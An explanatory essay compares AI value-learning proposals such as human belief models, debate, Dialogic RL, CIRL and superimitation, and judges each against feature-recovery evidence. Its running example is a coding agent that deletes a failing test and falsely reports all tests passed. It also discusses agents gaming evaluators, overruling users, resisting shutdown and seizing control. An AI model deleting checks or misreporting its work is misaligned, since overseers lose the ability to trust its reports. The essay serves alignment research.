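Researchers who study the insides of neural networks look for similar translations. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers called activations, which mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for a concept people recognize. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the strength of each feature as

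$$z = f(Wx + b)$$

Here W is a matrix like Φ, b is a list of constants, and f is a rule that sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without f and b, the formula would be the kind of linear translation Lang and Forré need.

### A proposal to use foundation models

If a linear map can extract most human concepts from the activations of a large AI model, developers don't have to list the concepts. Lang and Forré therefore propose a four-step method for building the covering model from a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad range of data.

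1. Give the foundation model full information about a trajectory, and use its activations as the description of what really happened, λ̂(ξ).
2. Adapt the model so that when it gets only what the evaluator saw, its activations represent what the evaluator would believe. These activations serve as ε̂(x).
3. Find a list of values ŵ that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the activations in step 2.
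4. Apply the same ŵ to the activations in step 1, and train the AI to get a high score on the result.

The evaluator in the earlier example missed a vulnerability in a long program but spotted one in a short program. In step 2, the activations should indicate a vulnerability only for the short program, so the fit in step 3 gives the same penalty of 8 points as before. In step 4, the activations indicate a vulnerability in the long program too, so its score falls from 6 to −2. This time, nobody had to think of vulnerabilities in advance.

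The adapted model is a human simulator like the one that researchers working on Eliciting Latent Knowledge want to avoid. But here developers build it on purpose and know which activations come from it.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to build this system, and Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary. It depends on five premises.

| Premise | If it is false |
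|---|---|
| What the evaluator cares about is a linear function of the activations | No amount of feedback will produce the right values |
| The adapted model represents the evaluator's beliefs, including the false ones | The fit credits or blames the wrong features |
| Activations mean the same thing before and after the adaptation | Values fitted to beliefs don't carry over to the facts |
| The model represents what really happened when it has full information | A successful fake keeps its high score |
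| The evaluator's beliefs vary in enough independent ways | Several lists of values fit, and the AI may learn a wrong one |

The closest published work is *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), in which a reward model scores trajectories using beliefs about hidden parts of the situation instead of observations alone. But software computes those beliefs from a learned model of how the world changes, without trying to imitate a person's mistakes. The paper traces how errors accumulate, from an inaccurate model of the world to inaccurate beliefs, then inaccurate features, and finally the wrong reward. Lang and Forré's proposal would have the same weakness, except that the errors would start in the model of the evaluator.

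### Are human concepts linear in the activations?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. Researchers have found directions for concepts including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the location of places, but they have also found counterexamples to the strong version.

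Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose an owner wants a robot to vacuum only on Saturdays, and the model's only information about the day is its position on this circle. A linear function that points at Saturday and assigns it a value of 1 also assigns 0.62 to Friday and Sunday, so the robot would learn that vacuuming on either day is more than half as good as vacuuming on Saturday.

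A network trained on the board game Othello is a subtler case. Linear classifiers trained to predict from its activations whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when they predicted instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move. The activations clearly encoded the position, but that player is white on some turns and black on others, so an evaluator who thinks in colors would have a concept that is not a linear function of the network's.

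The proposal needs something between the strong and the weak hypothesis, because only the concepts behind the evaluator's values have to be linear. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. Developers would therefore have to test the premise for each concept and each new model. The premise may be most likely to fail for rare concepts. In the survey, two language models had linear representations of relations common in text, such as that between a country and its capital, but researchers found none for rarer relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive.

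The proposal has to recover features from a network's activations, which can be difficult even if the network builds those activations by adding up feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial 100-number activations from a dictionary of 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. No linear formula can recover 3,200 independent features exactly from 100 numbers. If developers measure how far an activation points in one feature's direction, the 20 active features typically add an error of about 0.45, compared with a strength of about 1 for a feature that is present. With a penalty of 8 points for vulnerabilities, that error would typically change a perfectly secure program's score by 3.6 points.

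A sparse autoencoder's rule f is meant to remove this interference. Developers could use the autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations, but the autoencoder would then have to find the right features.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, whereas an evaluator may care most about events that are rare in the data, such as a security hole or an injury.

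Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts frozen, or nearly frozen, at random values. These scored 0.87 for how easily people could interpret their features, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. The tests evidently can't show whether an autoencoder has found real features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that an autoencoder can work well without finding features that another training run would reproduce.

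These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against Lang and Forré's idea. The artificial activations were built as linear sums of features, and three of the designs still missed most of those features, so a failed search doesn't show that a network lacks linear concepts. Developers who fit values to ratings also have guidance that an autoencoder lacks, since the ratings point them towards what the evaluator cares about.

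Developers would need many ratings, though. Each activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, has 2,304 numbers, and its dictionaries had 73,728 features, 32 times as many. Without further assumptions, determining every value could take one independent rating for each number in the raw activations, or one for each feature in the dictionary. Developers could use far fewer if they assumed that only a few dozen features mattered to the evaluator. This assumption would work like the symmetry in the button example, and would fail in the same way if it were wrong.

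### Does a direction keep its meaning?

Step 2 is supposed to change what the model represents as true without changing how it represents truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show how difficult this can be. They found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that separated true answers from false ones. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The separation along that direction reversed, so false answers to basic science questions now registered as true along it.

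Suppose the same thing happened to a "ball in hand" direction when developers adapted a model to an evaluator. When the evaluator believed the robot had grasped the ball, the direction would register −1 instead of +1. If the evaluator valued a grasp at 4, the fit would give the direction a value of −4. The robot would then lose 4 points for a real grasp, which registers as +1 in the unadapted model, and would learn to leave the ball alone.

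The researchers next looked for a direction that opposite day did not flip, and replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Questions about chakras still flipped, but general science questions stayed roughly where they were. This is close to what step 2 requires, because a model playing a believer represented the believer's claims as true and left most other things unchanged. The effect was much weaker when the model had merely written a story, so describing an evaluator to a model may achieve less than having the model play one. But developers who see a flipped direction can't easily tell whether the belief or the meaning of the direction has changed.

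In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in a language model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They compared instructions in the prompt with further training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented the claim as true. By one measure, both methods worked, since linear classifiers trained on ordinary questions mostly labelled the implanted claims true and the real facts false, except when the claim was absurd.

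A stricter test gave less favorable results. The researchers trained classifiers to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, and these caught most of the falsehoods. They missed only the most plausible ones, which had been implanted by training on documents. This matters because step 3 also searches for any direction that explains the ratings. If artificial beliefs leave a trace in the activations, the fit may assign value to that trace, and that value will be lost when developers switch to the unadapted model.

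Beliefs implanted by a prompt also collapsed when another AI argued against them, though this seems a minor problem here, since nobody would argue with the adapted model. Training on documents made beliefs sturdier, but *Believe It or Not* used a separate set of documents for each fact. An evaluator may form a new false belief with every video, so developers would have to teach the model general patterns in how people misperceive things. Even sturdy beliefs may have limited influence. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that implanting beliefs through training on documents failed to stop a model's misbehavior from spreading after training on reward hacking.

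### Can a model predict what people get wrong?

Psychologists use stories to test whether someone can keep track of another person's false belief. In one such story, a character puts an object in a box and leaves, someone else moves it, and the person being tested is asked where the character will look. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave this kind of task to 41 open-weight language models. According to the abstract of a talk at Rutgers (2026), models respond to what the characters believe, but reliably less than most of the people tested. The strongest current models may do better. But these stories describe who saw what, while a developer needs to know what a particular person concluded from a blurry video or 500 lines of code.

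A model that is too insensitive to other people's beliefs will probably err towards representing the evaluator as believing what is true. Suppose the evaluator rates a secure program 6 and gives the same rating to an equally useful program with a vulnerability they missed. If the adapted model represents them as having noticed it, the fit gives vulnerabilities a value of 0. Ordinary RLHF makes the same mistake, so developers would have gained nothing but lost little. The opposite error could be worse. If the evaluator notices a vulnerability in a short program and rates it −2, but the adapted model represents them as having missed it, the fit has to attribute the low rating to something else, perhaps the program's shortness.

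*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) offers some encouragement. In a task that involved collecting evidence and drawing conclusions from it, models that reasoned at length updated their beliefs much as people did. But reasoning also made the models much better at the task, so some of the resemblance may come from people and models both being right, whereas Lang and Forré's method needs models to resemble people where people are wrong.

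The adapted model would also have to predict how capable the evaluator thinks the AI is. In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues confirmed that this belief significantly affects which behavior participants prefer, and found that simple interventions can change the belief. Developers might therefore find it easier to give all evaluators the same accurate information about the AI than to predict what each one assumes.

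Developers could test the most doubtful premises without training an AI on anyone's values. They could show people videos, some misleading, of a simulated hand and ask after each whether the hand was holding the ball. Next they would find the direction for "ball in hand" in an unadapted model that has the simulator's exact positions. They would then read the same direction in the adapted model, giving it only the video. If this predicted people's wrong answers as well as their right ones, steps 2 and 4 would have some support. If it failed on this simple task, there would be little reason to try it on long programs.

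## How the proposals compare with other ways of learning values

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix its billing software. After the agent's changes, one of the software's 40 automated tests fails because the program now charges some customers twice. The agent deletes that test and reports that all tests passed, and the evaluator sees only the report.

According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs quite often cheat when they work for a long time on very difficult tasks. They don't make the cheating clear in what they write, and often don't mention it even when the user would obviously want to know.

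Suppose an evaluator values working software at 10 points, an openly reported failure at 4, because someone can fix it before release, and a hidden failure at −5. An agent that has learned these values will admit a failure. Whether an agent learns them depends on how its developers teach it.

### One hidden failure, five methods

With ordinary reward modeling, developers collect ratings of reports. An evaluator who believes a clean report gives it 10 points, so the agent learns to delete any test it can't pass. If the evaluator instead thinks a clean report hides a failure with probability s, the report is worth 10(1 − s) − 5s = 10 − 15s to them. That is still more than the 4 points for an honest report when s is below 40%, so suspicion helps only if it is strong.

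*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed a remedy called recursive reward modeling. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can easily evaluate, such as listing the differences between two folders. These assistants then help people evaluate harder work, which lets developers train more capable assistants, and the process repeats. In the billing case, an assistant flags a missing test, and the evaluator lowers the rating to −5.

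By the same arithmetic, honesty is the agent's better strategy once the assistant catches more than 40% of hidden failures, provided its misses are random. They probably won't be random, and the agent can learn to exploit any pattern in them. If the assistant notices deleted tests but not tests rewritten to always pass, the agent will learn to rewrite them. The method depends on checking work being easier than doing it at every level, and on errors not accumulating from one level to the next.

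In a debate, a second AI earns its reward by showing that the agent's report is false. It names the missing test, and the judge only has to open one file to check. The agent might reply that the test was out of date. If the truth of that reply depends on how hundreds of parts of the software interact, the agent could use it to build an obfuscated argument. Even a correct verdict establishes only that the report was false, so the agent can't learn from it that the evaluator minds a hidden failure 9 points more than an open one.

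Under Dialogic RL, the agent would ask the user questions beforehand, such as how much they would value a release in which one of the original tests fails or no longer exists and the report doesn't mention it. The user can answer −5 without seeing a misleading report, because the question is about the software, not about what the user will be shown. But someone has to think of the question, and the user has to understand it. If the annotation reads "all tests pass" and the formula counts only the tests that still exist, the user will give 10 points to what the agent did.

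Developers with a human belief model would start from the rating of 10. They know the evaluator thought the software worked and no test was missing, so they attribute the 10 points to working software, not to what the agent did. This leaves the value of a hidden failure unknown. To make the model complete, they need a rating from a case where the evaluator noticed a deleted test. They also need a way to detect deletions, which is easy here because programmers' tools record every change to the code. They may still infer the wrong value if they are wrong about what the evaluator believed.

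### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behavior to the rewards they are pursuing. It needs an assumption about how people choose, usually that they are more likely to pick an action the more it is worth to them. Write θ for a hypothesis about the person's values, Q_θ(a) for what action a is worth under that hypothesis, and β for how reliably the person picks the best action. After seeing the person do a, the AI updates its beliefs by

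$$P(\theta \mid a) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(b)}}$$

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats value learning as a two-player game. The person and the AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The AI therefore has a reason to watch, ask and defer, and the person has a reason to teach. In the standard version, both players can see the full state of the world.

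That last condition causes trouble in the billing case, where the evaluator reads the report and releases the software. Suppose the AI thinks the evaluator is either careful, and would lose 5 points by releasing software with a hidden failure, or hasty, and would gain 10 from any quick release. Not releasing is worth 0 to both. With β at 1, a careful evaluator would release this software only 0.7% of the time, and a hasty one almost always. If the AI starts out 99% sure that the evaluator is careful, one release lowers that to 40%, and a second to 0.4%. The AI is then almost certain that the evaluator doesn't mind hidden failures, although the evaluator didn't know the software had one.

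An AI that knew the evaluator had seen only the report would have learned nothing from the release, because careful people also release software they think works. So CIRL needs much the same information about the evaluator's beliefs as Lang and Forré's method.

Armstrong and Mindermann make a more basic objection, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses. They treat behavior as the joint product of a person's values and the way the person turns values into actions, and argue that behavior alone can't separate the two. For example, an evaluator who releases software after every clean report may want working software and trust reports too easily. The evaluator may instead be perfectly rational and want only to release software after clean reports, or may want nothing and act out of habit. The evaluator may even want broken software but be so bad at getting it that they always do the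 opposite of what they should. All four accounts predict the same behavior, so watching the evaluator for longer wouldn't show which is correct.

Choosing the simplest account doesn't help, because the strange accounts don't have to describe anyone's actual biases and so are at least as simple. The argument also applies to dialogic RL, because answering a question is also behavior. Dialogic RL therefore depends on the assumption that uncorrupted people who understand a question mostly answer it sincerely. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, but it still has to come from outside the data.

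| Method | Data | What the AI learns in the billing case | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | Ratings of reports | A clean report is worth 10 | Evaluators can see how good the work is | The agent hides failures |
| Recursive reward modeling | Ratings made with AI help | A hidden failure is worth −5, if an assistant finds it | Checking is easier than doing | The agent exploits what assistants miss |
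| Debate | Verdicts | The report is false | The judge gets the last step right | Neither side can locate the flaw |
| Dialogic RL | Answers to formal questions | A hidden failure is worth −5 | The user understands the annotations | A mistranslated question, or one nobody asks |
| Human belief model | Ratings, plus what the evaluator believed | Working software is worth 10; a hidden failure needs another rating | Developers know the evaluator's beliefs | Ambiguity, or wrong beliefs |
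| CIRL | The person's actions | The evaluator doesn't mind hidden failures | The AI knows how the person chooses and what they can see | Ignorance looks like indifference |

### Attacks through predicted futures

Christiano's iterated amplification also gives people AI assistants, but it trains an AI to imitate a person rather than to earn high ratings. It starts with an AI that predicts how a person would answer questions in, for example, an hour. The person then answers harder questions by splitting them into parts and giving those to copies of this AI. Developers train a new AI to predict the person's resulting answers, a step called distillation, and the person uses it as the next assistant. If each person delegates ten questions, then after three rounds the AI imitates a hierarchy of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. In the billing case, one assistant could list the original tests,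 another the current ones, and a third the differences. The scheme fails if a task can't be split up this way or if prediction errors build up.

Amplification relies on predicting what people will write, so it is vulnerable if a hostile AI writes the answer in the predicted future. Such an AI could influence the present even if it never exists. Kosoy thinks Dialogic RL resists this attack better.

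This risk grows with how far ahead the AI has to predict. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a hostile AI takes over. A prediction of what someone will write after ten years of thought then has nearly a 10% chance of describing a hostile AI's work. For a prediction one hour ahead, the chance is about one in a million. Even if all 1,111 people in the hierarchy ran that risk separately, the total would be about 0.1%. Kosoy accepts that many short steps reduce the danger, but points out that some remains because a hostile AI might already exist when the developers run the system.

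In Dialogic RL, how much a predicted answer counts depends on the user's own estimate of the chance that a hostile AI wrote it. Suppose the answer recommends a plan that is worth 10 points if the user wrote the answer and −1,000 if a hostile AI did. If the user thinks the chance of an attack is 1%, the plan's expected value is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so the AI rejects it. If the user thinks the chance is 0.1%, the expected value is about 9, and the AI goes ahead, even if the real chance is 5% and the plan's expected value is therefore about −40.

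Kosoy is right that her scheme has a way to account for this danger and plain imitation does not. That is a large advantage over forecasting ten years of thought, but it is a small one over amplification in one-hour steps, and it disappears if the user's estimate is wrong. There is also some dispute about how dangerous imitation is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate people could wipe out humanity, including one of Christiano's, and argue that all six are flawed.

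### Which AI is easier to correct?

Kosoy also compares an AI with low dangerousness to CIRL, which she considers much less corrigible. CIRL does give an AI a reason to accept correction. Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 70% chance that releasing the software is worth 10 points and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Releasing it immediately is worth 7 − 6 = 1 point on average. If the agent instead leaves the decision to a user who always chooses correctly, the user will block the bad release, and the average rises to 7.

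This reason to defer depends on the agent's model of the user. If the agent thinks the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, and the agent will overrule the user when e is above 46%. If it is mistakenly certain that the release is good, it expects to gain nothing by waiting for the user, so it will go ahead if delay causes even a slight loss. Kosoy objects that CIRL guarantees nothing in such cases. She adds that even when the truth is among the AI's hypotheses, nobody has found a general guarantee, and there may not be one, because the AI may never get enough information.

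The criticism is correct, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because CIRL is a way to build an AI, while low dangerousness is a requirement that an AI may or may not meet. Kosoy makes this distinction when a commenter compares dangerousness with another method. An AI that met the requirement would be easier to correct almost by definition. Nobody has shown that Dialogic RL meets it, and Kosoy's argument about unheard rebuttals suggests that it can't if it relies on debate. Designers could also add the requirement to CIRL.

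She has since become less interested in corrigibility. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls it "not especially natural" and therefore hard to formalize, though she thinks weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle may be feasible. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* is more favorable to corrigibility. It summarizes one paper that proves aligning an AI to all human values is intractable, and another that places corrigibility within a narrow set of goals to which this result does not apply. If that holds up, a small set of goals about accepting correction may be a more realistic target than everything a user values.

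### Reading values from the user as a program

Kosoy's later protocol doesn't ask the user anything. She first called it PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and now calls it Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as someone else but doing it much better, for example because the imitator can run calculations that the original can't.

The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, each of which implies that certain programs are running in it. Kosoy treats a person as one of these programs. For every hypothesis, the AI

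1. finds all the programs that are agents,
2. works out which of them is the user, and discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one,
3. infers what that user values.

It then chooses the policy with the best average result, judging each hypothesis by the values of its own user.

Kosoy's proposal has the AI identify its user through cause and effect. Suppose the AI starts up in a room with one person. The person can read everything the AI prints, and the AI watches them through a camera. The AI and this person affect each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do, so the AI takes this person to be its user. It uses only the person as they were before it could influence them, so it has nothing to gain by changing them. The room should contain no other agents, because the AI might serve the wrong one.

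The inference of values is Kosoy's answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. Write K for the number of bits in the shortest description of something, and U(π) for how well policy π does by the values U. In a simplified form that leaves out the agent's beliefs, a policy's degree of agency is

$$A(\pi) = \max_{U}\Big[\min_{\pi'\,:\;U(\pi')\,\ge\,U(\pi)} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U)\Big]$$

The values U that score highest are the candidates for what the agent wants. They must be simple, and it must be hard to do as well by them as the agent does. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe what the evaluator would do in every situation. The four accounts of the evaluator might then score as follows.

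| What the evaluator wants | Bits in the shortest policy that does as well | Bits needed to describe the values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software, among other ordinary things | 600,000 | 10,000 | 590,000 |
| To act exactly as they do | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of the ordinary things | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

The strange accounts all do badly. This improves on asking for the simplest account, but it also assumes that people are good at getting what they want, and behavior can't confirm that assumption.

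The score still barely distinguishes a person who values quick releases from one who makes a careless mistake. Suppose the evaluator's habit of trusting clean reports takes 20 bits to describe. Counting the habit as one of their values lowers one term of the score by 20 bits. It can't raise the other term by much more than 20, because adding the habit to a policy takes only about 20 extra bits. Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's inferred values would be essentially unique, but she later noted that the conjecture is false as she stated it, though other versions might be true.

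In the billing case, a working version would do better than CIRL. The AI would have access to the evaluator's whole program, so it could calculate what they would do if they saw the deleted test. It wouldn't assume they didn't care about the deletion when they just didn't know about it.

### What the AI gains and loses by not asking

An AI that asks no questions can't manipulate anyone through them, and it needs no annotations that the user might misunderstand. Kosoy also thinks the protocol limits the AI's abilities less than competing proposals do, because nobody has to understand the AI's plans. She still wants an AI that does what is best according to the user's own values and beliefs, which was also the goal of Dialogic RL.

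But without questions, the AI needs some other reason to share the user's beliefs. Kosoy relies on a conjecture that two agents of the right kind in the same universe will come to similar conclusions if they start with similar assumptions and see mostly the same evidence. This is supposed to protect the AI against hypotheses designed to mislead it, for example that it lives in a simulation whose hostile creators will reward it for betraying its user. Anyone who simulated the AI's experiences in enough detail would also have to simulate the user it is watching, so the user should find the hypothesis about as plausible as the AI does. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it isn't clear that people are agents of the right kind.

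The greatest loss in giving up dialogue is the chance to correct mistakes. A Dialogic RL agent could find out with one question whether the evaluator's haste was a preference or an oversight. A superimitator has to infer the answer from theory, and Kosoy acknowledges that once it is confident it has identified its user and their values, it will defer to the user only as far as those values require. If it has inferred the values wrongly, it may give the user's protests little weight.

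Some philosophers would say that there is nothing definite to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a single scale of value ignores the possibility that some values can't be compared, and that rational people needn't act as if they had such a scale. Kosoy considers this kind of objection confused, because asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have values, at least approximately. In the same way, astronomers can talk about the sun's center of mass without knowing exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good defense of approximation, but it helps less when someone can't say whether honesty matters more to them than a deadline. In Dialogic RL they can refuse to answer, while a superimitator acts on whatever its formula gives.

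*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* criticizes both CIRL and superimitation for requiring developers to write down exactly what it means for an AI to serve a person, and doubts that anyone could be sure of having got this right. For instance, an AI that serves "whoever controls this terminal" might seize the terminal and serve itself. Superimitation addresses that example by fixing the user's identity before the AI acts. The general worry remains, and the post expresses the hope that Kosoy and her colleague Alex Appel won't decide on their own that they have solved the problem and build a superintelligence.

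Kosoy replied that she hopes to build one on this basis or a later version of it, but only once the theory is much further developed and her group has tested the assumptions mathematically and on small models. Even then, she would build it only if she could no longer wait for stronger evidence because other projects were about to produce a dangerous superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would bind her own group, but won't promise to wait for an academic consensus. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the group, she is more reserved and calls the protocol "one candidate approach". The protocol still exists only as an informal description.

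### Byrnes's doubts about regret bounds

In both dialogic RL and superimitation, Kosoy first looks for a precise requirement that would make an AI safe, then for an algorithm that provably meets it. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes explains why he thinks this strategy may skip the hardest part.

Byrnes can't find an error in the argument that low regret rules out resistance to shutdown, but he suspects that it moves the difficulty to proving that regret is low. If a certain kind of AI fails whenever its concepts change unless it has a special mechanism to prevent this, then no regret bound holds for that AI without the mechanism, and any proof of a bound would have to account for it.

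Byrnes expects the same of goals that arise inside the AI. To help someone invent a better microscope, an AI might have to notice that an obscure branch of mathematics could be relevant to lenses, decide to study it, and learn which ways of thinking work. He calls this reinforcement learning on thoughts. An AI that pursues understanding in this way might realize that it will understand more if nobody can switch it off. He thinks an AI that only adjusts the probabilities of a list of hypotheses would avoid this problem but wouldn't invent anything important.

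Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a theorem can show that a code is secure against every possible attack without listing the attacks, as long as its assumptions hold. She agrees that advanced AIs will have to learn how to think, and says that Turing reinforcement learning is her attempt to formalize this. She denies having a particular type of algorithm in mind. Her theory does include hostile goals, as hypotheses that are themselves dangerous agents. She starts with strong assumptions, intending to weaken them later, as she did with the advisors in her work on delegation.

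Kosoy's replies address the charge that she ignores goals inside the AI, but Byrnes's main prediction is about what a proof will have to contain, and only a proof can refute it. The comparison with cryptography is also limited. Cryptographers know exactly which algorithm they are running, while Kosoy concedes that little can be proved about deep learning because people understand it so poorly.

How much a bound would guarantee depends on its size. Suppose the best policy would earn 10,000 points over many coding tasks, and a theorem limits the agent's regret to 1%, or 100 points. The agent couldn't routinely delete tests. But a hidden failure scores only 9 points lower than an open one, so the agent could hide 11 failures and stay within the bound. The theorem would rule out a certain loss of 1,000 points from a disaster, but not a 10% chance of that loss.

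### Combining the methods

The proposals could be combined in the billing case. A critic would point out the missing test, and software would confirm from the record of changes that it is missing. Developers would ask evaluators what they believed when they rated earlier reports and use the answers to reinterpret the ratings. The agent would ask the user about anything the ratings leave unclear. Dialogue could supply separate evidence of what people believed, which is what human belief models most lack. Debate could supply the refutations that Dialogic RL needs for its annotations.

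The trouble is that debate changes the beliefs that the other methods try to record. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a clean report hides a failure. After a critic's argument, they raise this to 80% and rate the report at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. Developers who still assume 10% will look for a value h that satisfies

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1\,h = -2$$

and conclude that a hidden failure is worth −110 instead of −5. The agent might then refuse to touch any test, even to correct an obvious mistake in it. The developers have to ask about beliefs after the debate and not before.

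Debate also conflicts with quantilization, because quantilization weakens the debaters. If a quantilized critic has a 90% chance of making the right move in each round, it will usually expose a deleted test, which takes one move. In an argument that takes 20 correct moves in a row, its chance of making them all is 12%.

The hardest conflict to engineer away is over whose beliefs should guide the AI. Lang and Forré apply the evaluator's values to what really happened, as the developers' software describes it. Dialogic RL applies the user's values to the world as the user believes it to be. Suppose the agent wants to delete a test, which would gain 1 point if the test is obsolete and lose 9 if it isn't. The agent is 95% sure the test is obsolete, so it values the deletion at 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points. The user thinks the chance is only 20%, which makes the deletion worth 0.2 − 7.2 = −7 points.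 An AI built on Lang and Forré's principle would delete the test, while one built on Dialogic RL's would keep it. Asking how far the user trusts the AI's judgment, as Demski suggests, would help, but the user would have to base that trust on the agent's record, which the agent itself reports.
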